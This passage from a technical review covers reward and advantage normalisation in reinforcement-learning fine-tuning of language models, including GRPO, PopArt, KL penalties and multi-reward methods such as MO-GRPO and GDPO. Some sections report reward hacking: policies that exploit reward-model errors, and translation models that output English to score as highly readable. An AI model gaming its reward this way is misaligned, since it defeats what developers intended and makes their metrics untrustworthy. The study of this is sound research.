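$$C = 2.5 \times \text{the average of } \sqrt{p(1-p)} \text{ over prompts and steps}.$$

Dividing by the spread improves the limit if $C$ is below 1, which happens when the average spread is below 0.4. A prompt has a spread of 0.4 when the policy solves it 20% or 80% of the time. If the policy solved every prompt half of the time, $C$ would be 1.25 and the limit would be worse. In training runs on primary-school mathematics, $C$ ended at 0.28 for easier problems and 0.45 for harder ones. But a better limit doesn't guarantee faster learning, and the proof assumes that an update for one prompt doesn't affect the others. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training but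 became increasingly coupled later.

They then compared three divisors, each time subtracting the group mean first and using eight responses per prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. The first three columns are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and the last is for a 7-billion-parameter model tested on its own training problems.

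| Divisor | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH, level 2 | 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's spread (GRPO) | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| Batch's spread | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

With the smaller model, dividing by the group's spread gave the best results on all three tests. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO was about 7 points ahead of training without the division on the harder problems, and the gap then narrowed. Ge and colleagues attribute this to differences in success rates between problems, which are small at first and grow as the policy learns some problems sooner than others. With the larger model there was no clear difference between the methods. It already solved 68% of its training problems at the start,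 so few prompts still produced an update, and those had similar success rates. In a single run on harder training problems, dividing by the group's spread was best for the larger model too.

The size of the smaller model's gain is hard to reconcile with the theory. In a mixed group of eight, $1/\sigma$ lies between 2.0 and 3.0, so GRPO can give one prompt at most 1.5 times the weight of another, as Ge and colleagues note. In the theory, the ratio can grow without limit. A ratio of 1.5 seems a small cause for a 7-point gap, and the same limit applied to the larger model, which showed no gap.

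Ge and colleagues also propose a method that removes the difficulty weighting but keeps the adaptive steps. It draws prompts in proportion to their estimated spread and then divides by the spread, as GRPO does. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points towards a higher average success rate, as Dr. GRPO's does. On the larger model this method reached 87.1%, one point above training without the division, and its lead was greatest early in training. The method seldom draws prompts that look solved, which is a weakness under distribution shift. If a stricter grader makes such a prompt informative again, the method may not draw it for a long time.

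*Magistral* found that the choice of normaliser made no significant difference, which fits the view that the division matters only when prompts differ. Its developers had a model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and removed those it never solved or solved too easily, then repeated the procedure with a stronger model. This filtering and a check for faulty reference answers left 38,000 of 501,000 problems. The remaining problems probably had fairly similar success rates, at least at first, and dividing by nearly equal spreads changes little besides the overall step size.

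### Several tasks in one run

The choice of divisor matters more when tasks have very different reward scales. For example, half of the responses in a batch might come from a coding task with pass-or-fail rewards and half from a writing task scored by a reward model. After the group means are subtracted, the coding rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the writing rewards have one of 2. The table shows the standard deviation of each task's advantages after dividing by the spread of the whole batch or of the task alone.

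| Situation | Batch divisor: coding | Batch divisor: writing | Task divisor: coding | Task divisor: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding alone | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Writing added | 0.28 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing scores bunch together (spread 0.2) | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding nearly mastered (spread 0.1) | 0.07 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

A batch divisor doesn't change the ratio between the tasks, so writing keeps five times the influence of coding merely because of the units of its reward. It also makes each task's step size depend on the other task. Adding the writing task shrinks the coding advantages by a factor of 3.6, although the coding task itself hasn't changed. If the writing scores later bunch together, the coding advantages grow by a factor of 4.6.

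Using a separate divisor for each task prevents both effects. Adding a task then doesn't change the scale of the others, though each gets a smaller share of the batch. *AgentRL* normalises this way, and its success rate is lower without this step, which suggests that balancing tasks helps.

The drawback appears when the policy has nearly mastered a task, because a task divisor keeps the advantages at a standard deviation of 1 however little there is left to learn. If the policy solves 99% of the attempts at every coding prompt, each remaining failure gets an advantage of −9.95. Some of those failures may come from errors in the tests. As the policy improves, such errors make up a growing share of the failures, and the task divisor gives them a growing influence on parameters that all tasks share. With a batch divisor, the coding task instead loses influence as the policy masters it, as the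 last row of the table shows. Cross-Task Advantage Normalization limits the inflation of the advantages by using a divisor that changes slowly.

GRPO's divisor for each prompt also puts tasks with different units on the same scale. As the policy masters a task with pass-or-fail rewards, more groups are entirely correct and provide no learning signal, so the task gradually loses influence. If a reward model scores the responses instead, those in a group almost never get exactly the same score, so the task keeps its full influence even as the differences between responses shrink towards the level of the noise.

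A task divisor also depends on whether the program computes the spread before or after subtracting the group means. Suppose a task at first has only hard prompts, whose responses score around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Developers then add an equal number of easy prompts, whose responses score around 0.8 with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of the raw rewards rises from 0.05 to 0.30 because it now includes the difference between hard and easy prompts. Dividing by it shrinks every advantage in the task to about a sixth. The spread within each prompt is still 0.05, so a divisor computed after subtracting the group means would not change.

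## Value networks, reward models and the KL penalty when the reward scale moves

If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, GRPO's advantages stay the same, because the mean and spread of each group grow by the same factor. In PPO, however, the value network has to predict returns that are ten times larger, and a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient has only a tenth of the weight relative to the reward. A normaliser whose statistics change during training can cause the same problems even when the scale of the raw rewards stays constant.

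### How PopArt corrects a value network

A value network learns more easily when its targets have a mean near 0 and a spread near 1, so some algorithms train it on normalised returns. If $m$ and $s$ are the running mean and spread of the returns and the network's output is $n$, the prediction in the original units is

$$v = s\,n + m.$$

Every update to $m$ or $s$ then changes the predictions for all states, although the network has learned nothing new. Suppose $m$ is 0, $s$ is 1 and the network outputs 2, so it predicts a return of 2. A few very large returns then move the mean $m$ to 5 and the spread $s$ to 10. The same output now gives a predicted return of $10\times 2+5 = 25$.

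This error also affects the policy. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) compute the normalised advantage of a return $G$ as $(G-m)/s - n$. Before the change, the network predicted a return of 2, so that return should have an advantage of 0, but the new statistics give $(2-5)/10-2 = -2.3$. A return of 12 beats the prediction by 10 but still gets −1.3, so the update makes that outcome less likely.

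PopArt, the method by van Hasselt and colleagues, removes this error by changing the network's last layer whenever the statistics change. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The last layer computes $n = w\cdot h + c$, where $h$ is the output of the layer before it, and $w$ and $c$ are parameters. For new statistics $m'$ and $s'$, the prediction stays the same for every possible $h$ if

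$$s'(w'\cdot h + c') + m' = s(w\cdot h + c) + m.$$

Matching the terms that contain $h$ and those that do not gives

$$w' = \frac{s}{s'}\,w, \qquad c' = \frac{s\,c + m - m'}{s'}.$$

In the example, let $w\cdot h$ be 1.5 and $c$ be 0.5. The correction changes these to 0.15 and $(0.5+0-5)/10 = -0.45$, so the network outputs −0.3, and its prediction is still $10\times(-0.3)+5 = 2$. A return of 2 now has an advantage of 0, and a return of 12 has an advantage of +1.

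The correction also allows the statistics to adapt much faster. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into their values, and made every thousandth example the number 65,535. Without the correction, the network did best when each new target had a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, because faster updates worsened its predictions for ordinary numbers. With the correction, the best weight was 0.32.

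### PopArt on Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games, using PopArt in place of reward clipping. Typical gradient sizes varied between games by a factor of less than 100 with PopArt, almost 10,000 with clipping and more than a million with neither. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference in score was only 0.4% of the gap between random and human play. Without clipping, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts, but the Time Pilot agent learned to go for a large immediate reward, which earned fewer points in the long run.

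The benefit was larger when one agent had to learn all the games. Hessel and colleagues gave each game its own running mean, running spread and value output, while all games shared one policy. The Atari figures below are median scores on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. The last row is the average score over 30 tasks in 3D environments, with each score capped at 100%.

| Tasks | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
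|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, raw rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 three-dimensional tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

In 2018 the normalised agent was the first single agent to exceed median human performance on the full set of games. An agent with separate value outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than the original agent, so the extra outputs do not explain the gain. The result mainly shows the value of keeping separate statistics for each task. The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never rose above 15 in Bowling, so with raw rewards and no normalisation a few games dominated the updates.

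PopArt did poorly in another Atari system from the same year. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent, Ape-X DQfD, that learned partly from recorded human play and compressed large values with a fixed function instead of a running scale. When the researchers replaced this function with PopArt, the agent learned some games but performed significantly worse overall. They suspect that PopArt's statistics adapted too slowly. A quarter of every training batch came from an expert player, so high rewards appeared from the start, and early updates may have damaged the network before the mean and spread caught up.

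A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the statistics start at a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, every return is 1,000, and each new return has a weight of 0.0001, the setting that van Hasselt and colleagues used on Atari. Even if the statistics are updated with each return before the network trains on it, the first normalised target is about 100 and the hundredth is still about 10.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lag. When Pohlen and colleagues removed the compressing function without replacing it, performance also became significantly worse. The function shrinks exceptional returns relative to ordinary ones within a game, which normalising by a mean and a spread cannot do, so PopArt may have performed worse simply because the agent lost this compression.

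### Scaling the error instead of the target

*Return-based Scaling* needs no correction of the last layer, because it leaves the network's predictions in their original units and divides only the prediction error. This error is $R + \gamma V' - V$, where $R$ is the reward, $V$ the predicted value of the current state and $V'$ that of the next. The divisor is the square root of

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

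The discount factor $\gamma$ has a variance because the algorithm sets it to 0 on the last step of an episode. If episodes last 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$ on all earlier steps, its variance is 0.0097. If the rewards have a variance of 1 and the squared returns average 2,500, $\sigma^2$ is about 25, so the method divides every error by about 5.

The formula uses the rewards and returns instead of the errors because errors shrink as the network improves. Dividing by their spread would therefore keep enlarging the remaining noise.

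Return-based scaling computes its statistics over all data since the start of training, and this long memory helped on the game Asterix. The game's score counter resets to zero at one million, which gives the agent a single reward of −1,000,000. With PopArt, the scale of the loss jumped and performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling remained stable. PopArt's short memory caused the trouble here, whereas Pohlen and colleagues suspected a memory that was too long.

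Over all 57 games, with one run per game, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value output. It helped greatly when the network had ten outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors and clipped or raw rewards. PopArt did almost as well with ten outputs on some measures but had a much lower median score. The long memory of return-based scaling would be a drawback after a lasting change, such as a retrained reward model, because a cumulative average adapts slowly late in training. *Return-based Scaling* leaves faster tracking to future work.

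### The offset and scale of a reward model

Training a reward model on comparisons between responses leaves the offset of its scores undetermined and sets their scale only indirectly. A difference of 1 between two scores means the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scored response, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The scale therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one response, not necessarily how much better it is. If people always choose the same response, the loss keeps falling as the difference in scores grows, so the scale depends on when training stops.

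In practice, a reward model's offset can be far more arbitrary than its scale. When Huang and colleagues trained reward models with different random seeds, the average score varied widely between models, but the spread of the scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2.

The offset matters once the reward includes a fixed score. Huang and colleagues also reproduced an older system that OpenAI released with its 2019 work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. That system gives −1 to any response that lacks a full stop in the right place. This is a penalty if ordinary responses score around 3, but it rewards the omission if they score around −5.

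The OpenAI code therefore normalises the reward model first. It samples responses from the original language model, measures the mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$ of their scores, and from then on computes

$$\tilde r = \frac{1}{s_0}\,r - \frac{m_0}{s_0}.$$

The fixed score of −1 is now one standard deviation below the original model's average. That model never changes, so these frozen statistics remain a valid reference while the policy trains.

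OpenAI's later summarisation system adjusts only the reward's offset, so that human-written summaries average 0. Huang and colleagues give −1 to summaries that never end, but this is not always a penalty, because a complete summary can score lower. In one of their examples, the largest reward model gave −3.4 to a complete summary written before reinforcement learning.

### Policy drift and a retrained reward model

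Suppose a reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Training raises the mean to 7 and reduces the standard deviation to 1. The developers then retrain the reward model, and the new one gives every response twice its old score plus 3. The table shows the scores of a response that is one standard deviation above the policy's mean at each stage. Its raw score is 5 at the start, 8 after training and 19 after the reward model changes.

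| Normaliser | At the start | After the policy improves | Just after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants from the initial policy | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |
| The same, recomputed for the new reward model | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Current batch statistics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running statistics that had caught up | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Frozen normalisation constants let developers track progress, since a normalised reward of 2.5 means that the response is much better than what the initial policy wrote. The constants fail when the reward model changes, unless developers score the same reference responses again and recompute them. OpenAI's 2019 code normalises both before and after it trains the reward model. Retraining also changes how the reward model ranks responses, so recomputing the constants only approximately matches the new reward scale to the old one. The match may be poor for the current policy if its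 responses no longer resemble the reference responses.

Normalising rewards with each batch's own statistics adjusts to a change in scale immediately, but hides whether rewards are improving from batch to batch. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, used a compromise for rewards that change on a known schedule. They learned a reward function from recordings of expert play and alternated between updating it and training the policy on it. After each update to the reward function, they recomputed the reward mean and standard deviation from the latest play data and kept both fixed until the next update.

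Between updates, a policy could therefore still earn above-average rewards, and the value network had stable targets. The best agents came close to the expert on a simple game of catching falling blocks. On a racing game they scored some points, but the expert scored more than 400. The experiments varied the amount of data and the form of the input but did not compare runs with and without normalisation, so Tucker and colleagues do not show how much normalisation contributed.

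PopArt's correction can make things worse when the reward model changes. Suppose the value network in the example predicts a raw reward of 8 for some prompt, which is +1 in normalised units, and the typical reward for this prompt under the new reward model is 19. If the developers immediately recompute the statistics as a mean of 17 and a spread of 2, 19 is also +1, so the network's normalised prediction is still right without any correction. PopArt would preserve the raw prediction of 8, which is now −4.5 in normalised units, and give a typical response an advantage of 5.5 instead of 0. The correction works when the estimated statistics of the same returns change, but a change in the reward's own units makes the old raw predictions wrong.

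The value network's predictions and the rewards can also be in different units at the start of a run. Developers often initialise the value network as a copy of the reward model, as Huang and colleagues do, so its first predictions have the reward model's offset and scale. These no longer match the rewards if the algorithm normalises them. The first predictions are also poor because the reward model's outputs before the final token are untrained and almost always negative. In one example, the output was between about −4 and −7 at most tokens and 0.65 at the end. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends training the value network before the policy starts to learn, and reports that this made training more stable.

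### Why reward scaling alone did not stabilise RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF* tested several normalisers on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored highly, and its responses had become longer and more predictable. Dividing rewards by a running spread, as in PPO's reward scaling, did not prevent this. A response that exploits an error in the reward model still outscores the others after division by a positive number.

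Normalising with the mean and spread of past rewards and then clipping the result made training more stable, but only for a time. Outdated statistics may explain part of this effect. Suppose the stored mean is 0 and the stored spread is 1, but the policy's rewards now average 2 with the same spread. If the code clips normalised rewards at 0.3, the tightest limit that *Secrets of RLHF* mentions, 96% of responses get exactly 0.3. Clipping removes the differences between these responses' rewards, whether those differences are real or errors, so the policy can learn little more from the reward model.

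Training stayed stable over the long run only with a penalty on the KL divergence or a bonus for varied output. The recommended recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards using historical statistics, then adds a KL penalty. It remained stable for 10,000 steps. The strength of the penalty depends on whether it is added before or after the rewards are normalised and clipped.

### The effective KL coefficient

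Let $b$ be the coefficient of the KL penalty. If the algorithm normalises the reward and then subtracts the penalty, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-m}{s}\right] - b\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{s}\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - m - b\,s\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

For a given $m$ and $s$, the factor $1/s$ and the constant $m$ do not affect which policy is best, so the algorithm looks for the same policy as one that uses raw rewards and a KL coefficient of $b\,s$. If $s$ falls from 2 to 0.5, this effective coefficient falls from $2b$ to $0.5b$, and the pull towards the reference model becomes four times weaker even though $b$ is unchanged.

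The best policy under a KL penalty shows how much this can matter. It has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{b\,s}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Take $b = 0.5$ and two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with raw rewards that differ by 1. At $s = 2$, the best policy gives the higher-scored response 2.7 times the probability of the other. At $s = 0.5$, the ratio is 55.

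The spread of rewards often falls as training succeeds, because the policy's responses become more alike. The penalty then weakens when the policy has already moved far from the reference model, where the reward model's training data contains the fewest comparable responses. A sudden jump in the average reward strengthens the penalty at first. In the earlier example, where a jump raised the running spread from 1 to 2.24, the effective coefficient would also rise by a factor of 2.24 and then fall back as the statistics adapted.

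PPO-max adds its KL penalty after normalisation, so this calculation applies to it. Freezing the normalisation constants avoids the problem because $s$ then stays fixed. The dependence on $s$ makes published coefficients hard to compare. *Secrets of RLHF* used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and found the penalty critical, but it notes that Anthropic used 0.001 and saw little effect. Different reward scales could explain part of this disagreement.

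GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, so the penalty's effective coefficient varies by prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, the division gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and the pull toward the reference model on those prompts becomes weaker relative to the reward by the same factor. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the penalty is the only term left in the update.

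*Return-based Scaling* makes a related point about value-based agents. If the size of the value loss changes greatly during training, any other loss term with a fixed coefficient will become either dominant or irrelevant. The agent in the study had no such term, so the experiments do not test this.

### Adding the penalty before normalisation

The effective coefficient stays at $b$ if the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward first and then divides the total by $s$:

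$$\frac{r - b\,k}{s} = \frac{1}{s}\,(r - b\,k).$$

Here $k$ is the response's contribution to the KL divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A change in $s$ now scales the reward and the penalty equally, so it still changes the size of the update but not the balance between reward and penalty. Normalising the advantages afterwards also preserves this balance, because they already include the penalty.

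OpenAI's 2019 code follows this order. It subtracts a penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. It then whitens these token rewards over each minibatch, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, except that this code adds the mean back:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r-m}{s} + m = \frac{r}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The last term is a constant added to every token's reward, so it can favour shorter or longer summaries. Suppose summaries typically have 30 tokens and a final score of 3, and the KL terms are negligible. The mean reward per token is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the constant is −0.086 and each extra token lowers the total reward by 0.086. If the typical score is −3 early in training, each extra token raises the total by 0.086. This assumes that the code ignores the empty positions after a summary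 ends. If it includes them, every summary receives the constant the same number of times, regardless of length.

The 2019 system always generated responses of the same length, which limits the problem. Summaries vary in length, and Huang and colleagues found that whitening the rewards led to shorter summaries, which their GPT judge preferred less often. The constant could explain the shorter summaries, but they did not test this. Length alone may explain the lower preference, since the judge's preferences also varied with summary length.

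### A coefficient that adapts

Developers can also let the coefficient respond to the measured KL divergence, which compensates for a change of scale from any source. In the 2019 code, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the update after a batch of $N$ responses is

$$b \leftarrow b\left(1 + \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\frac{N}{10{,}000}\right),$$

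with a target of 6 and a starting value of 0.15. If the spread falls and the policy drifts too far from the reference model, the coefficient rises until the divergence returns to its target.

The limit of 0.2 makes this correction slow. With 512 responses per batch, the coefficient can rise by at most 1% per step, so it needs at least 136 steps, or about 70,000 responses, to offset a fourfold fall in the spread. The coefficient starts to rise only after the divergence has exceeded the target.

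## Adding several rewards together

Developers often train a model on several rewards at once, for example one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for brevity. As with the KL penalty, the order of operations matters. Developers using GRPO usually add the raw rewards and then normalise the total, but they can instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results.

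### Why the reward with the largest spread dominates

Suppose the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ have means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ within a group, and their total has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $z_i = (R_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ be the standardised value of each reward. Adding first gives the advantage

$$A = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\mu_i)}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\,z_i,$$

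so each standardised reward has a weight proportional to its spread. Normalising first gives $\sum_i z_i$, in which all the weights are equal.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, state the same result as a correlation between each reward and the advantage:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $X_i$ is the sum of the covariances between $R_i$ and the other rewards. For uncorrelated rewards this is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, then $\sigma = \sqrt{26} = 5.1$, and the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. After separate scaling, both correlations are 0.71. Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves the imbalance in place, because $\sigma$ divides all the rewards equally.

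The imbalance is a problem if one reward varies more only because of its units or noise. But developers may have chosen the ranges deliberately, for example 1 point for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for style. The spreads then partly reflect the developers' priorities, and scaling each reward separately discards those priorities unless the developers add explicit weights.

### MO-GRPO

When several rewards are added together, the policy can raise the one with the largest spread at the expense of the others and no longer do what the developers intended. Ichihara and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them.

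In the simplest test of MO-GRPO, the policy chooses among 50 options, each with a fixed true value, and receives three noisy measurements of that value as rewards. The noise has standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the researchers also subtract a tenth of the first reward from the second. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. This is because, if the policy picks options at random, the true value accounts for about 9% of the variance in the advantage when the rewards are added first, and about 84% when they are scaled separately, as in MO-GRPO. The test therefore shows that separate scaling helps when the dominant reward is mostly noise, but it provides little evidence about rewards with conflicting aims.

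The translation experiments do involve such a conflict. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference. The other was a readability score, which varied roughly two to three times as much as BLEURT in the Japanese test texts. With a Llama model translating into Japanese, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words and so scored as highly readable. MO-GRPO slightly improved both scores, readability to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini judged each method's translation better than the untrained model's.

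| Base model and language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

Within a group, Dr. GRPO gives the rewards the same relative weights as GRPO, but it did better in four of the five cases. The relative weights therefore can't explain all the differences in the table.

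Improving the reward function gave GRPO much of the same benefit as switching to MO-GRPO. When Llama translated into Chinese, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language reduced GRPO's share to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO reached with the same penalty.

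Recomputing the statistics for each group was not essential either. A version that scaled each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured once on older translation data, also avoided reward hacking and performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that putting the rewards on a reasonable relative scale matters most. They warn that fixed statistics could make training unstable when the texts come from different domains, since the average readability of Llama's translations was 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media.

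The instruction-following experiment is harder to interpret. It combined a reward model that tends to prefer long responses with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. With Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO had little effect on either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict, but they report no independent measure of whether the responses improved.

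### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardise each reward within the group, but then normalise the sum over the whole batch:

$$A = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad \hat A = \frac{A - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\varepsilon}.$$

The weights $w_i$ express the developers' priorities. The batch step only divides all advantages by the same number, as in the REINFORCE++ variant for tool use. This keeps the size of the advantages stable when developers add more rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

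Liu and colleagues object to adding first mainly because it can give different outcomes the same advantages. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case, so passing both checks has twice the effect of passing one.

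Liu and colleagues give another example in which they state that GDPO would produce an update and GRPO would not, but with equal weights neither does. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardised values cancel when added with equal weights, and GDPO's advantages are zero too.

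Their experiments compare the methods on tool calls, mathematics and programming. The second goal in the table is the correct output format for tool calls and a response of at most 4,000 tokens for AIME problems. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second goal met, GRPO | Second goal met, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
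| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1 | 29.4 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2 | 53.1 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO kept more responses within the length limit in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten and lower in four. Both methods lowered accuracy somewhat on AIME in exchange for shorter responses, where the original models had scored 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%. In programming with three rewards, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors and fewer responses over the limit.

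Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did not solve the problem. On tool calls, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all responses in a group are equally correct, GRPO's division scales the remaining differences in format up to a standard deviation of 1. Without the division, these differences stay small, which may be why the model never learned the format.

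Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, directly measured how much one reward dominates another in a system that trains on mathematics problems without known answers. The agreement reward is the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer, plus a small bonus for format. The confidence reward measures how confident the model is in each token. When the researchers added the rewards before scaling them, the gradient from the confidence reward was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from the agreement reward. When they scaled each reward separately before adding, the two gradients were similar in size.

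One version scaled each reward before adding them, and the other added the rewards before scaling. This was the only difference, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0% with separate scaling and 69.4% with adding first. By step 280, it had fallen to 67.2% and 46.5% respectively. However, each result comes from a single run, and both versions included a penalty on changes to the tokens that contribute most to a loss of variety. Without this penalty, accuracy with separate scaling still collapsed, falling from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

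### A failing response that outranks a passing one

Separate scaling can also give a small secondary reward too much influence. Suppose four of eight programs pass their tests, so the standardised test reward is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The programs also receive style scores: one gets 0.49, six get 0.50 and one gets 0.51. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.005, so they standardise to −2, 0 and +2. If the program with the worst style passes and the one with the best style fails, equal weights give these results:

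| Program | Raw total | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, style 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Passes, style 0.49 | 1.49 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Fails, style 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.98 | 1 |
| Fails, style 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1 |

The raw totals rank the programs correctly, but scaling each reward separately makes a failing program more likely and a passing one less likely because of a 0.02 difference in style. Dividing by a small spread magnifies that difference, which may be only noise. GDPO's batch step does not restore the correct ranking.

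An appendix by Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, shows how small the secondary reward's weight must be to rule this out. Let the test reward have weight $1-\lambda$ and the secondary reward weight $\lambda$. If a share $p$ of the group passes, the standardised values of a pass and a failure differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is at least 2. Any two of $G$ standardised values differ by at most $\sqrt{2G}$. They reach this limit when one lies above the mean, the other lies equally far below it, and all the rest lie exactly on it. Every passing response therefore ranks above every failing one if $2(1-\lambda) > \lambda\sqrt{2G}$, or

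$$\lambda < \frac{2}{2+\sqrt{2G}}.$$

For a group of eight, the limit is 1/3. The example with the style scores is the worst case, and at $\lambda = 1/3$ the two misranked programs tie at zero. Larger groups need a smaller weight, because an outlier among many nearly equal scores becomes more extreme. The limit is 0.26 for 16 responses and 0.15 for 64.

PreciseCoder trains models to fix bugs without unnecessary changes to the code. Its secondary reward combines the share of bugs fixed with the share of edited lines that were needed. With six responses per group, the limit on $\lambda$ is 0.37, and Zhan and colleagues chose $1/3$. A repair that passes the tests then always gets a higher advantage than a failing one in the same group, and the secondary reward only affects the order among passes and among failures. They say the worst case is rare in their data because passing repairs also tend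 to score well on the secondary reward.

The guarantee requires a pass-or-fail main reward, because two graded scores can be arbitrarily close together. It also covers only groups with both passes and failures, which made up 35% of the groups in one of Zhan and colleagues' training runs. In the groups where all responses passed (51%) or all failed (14%), the secondary reward alone determines the ranking, even if its differences are noise. For PreciseCoder this mostly helps, because the secondary reward measures something useful where the tests provide no signal. When the researchers recomputed the advantages for that run, 65% of groups would have produced no update with the test reward alone, compared with 39% with both rewards.

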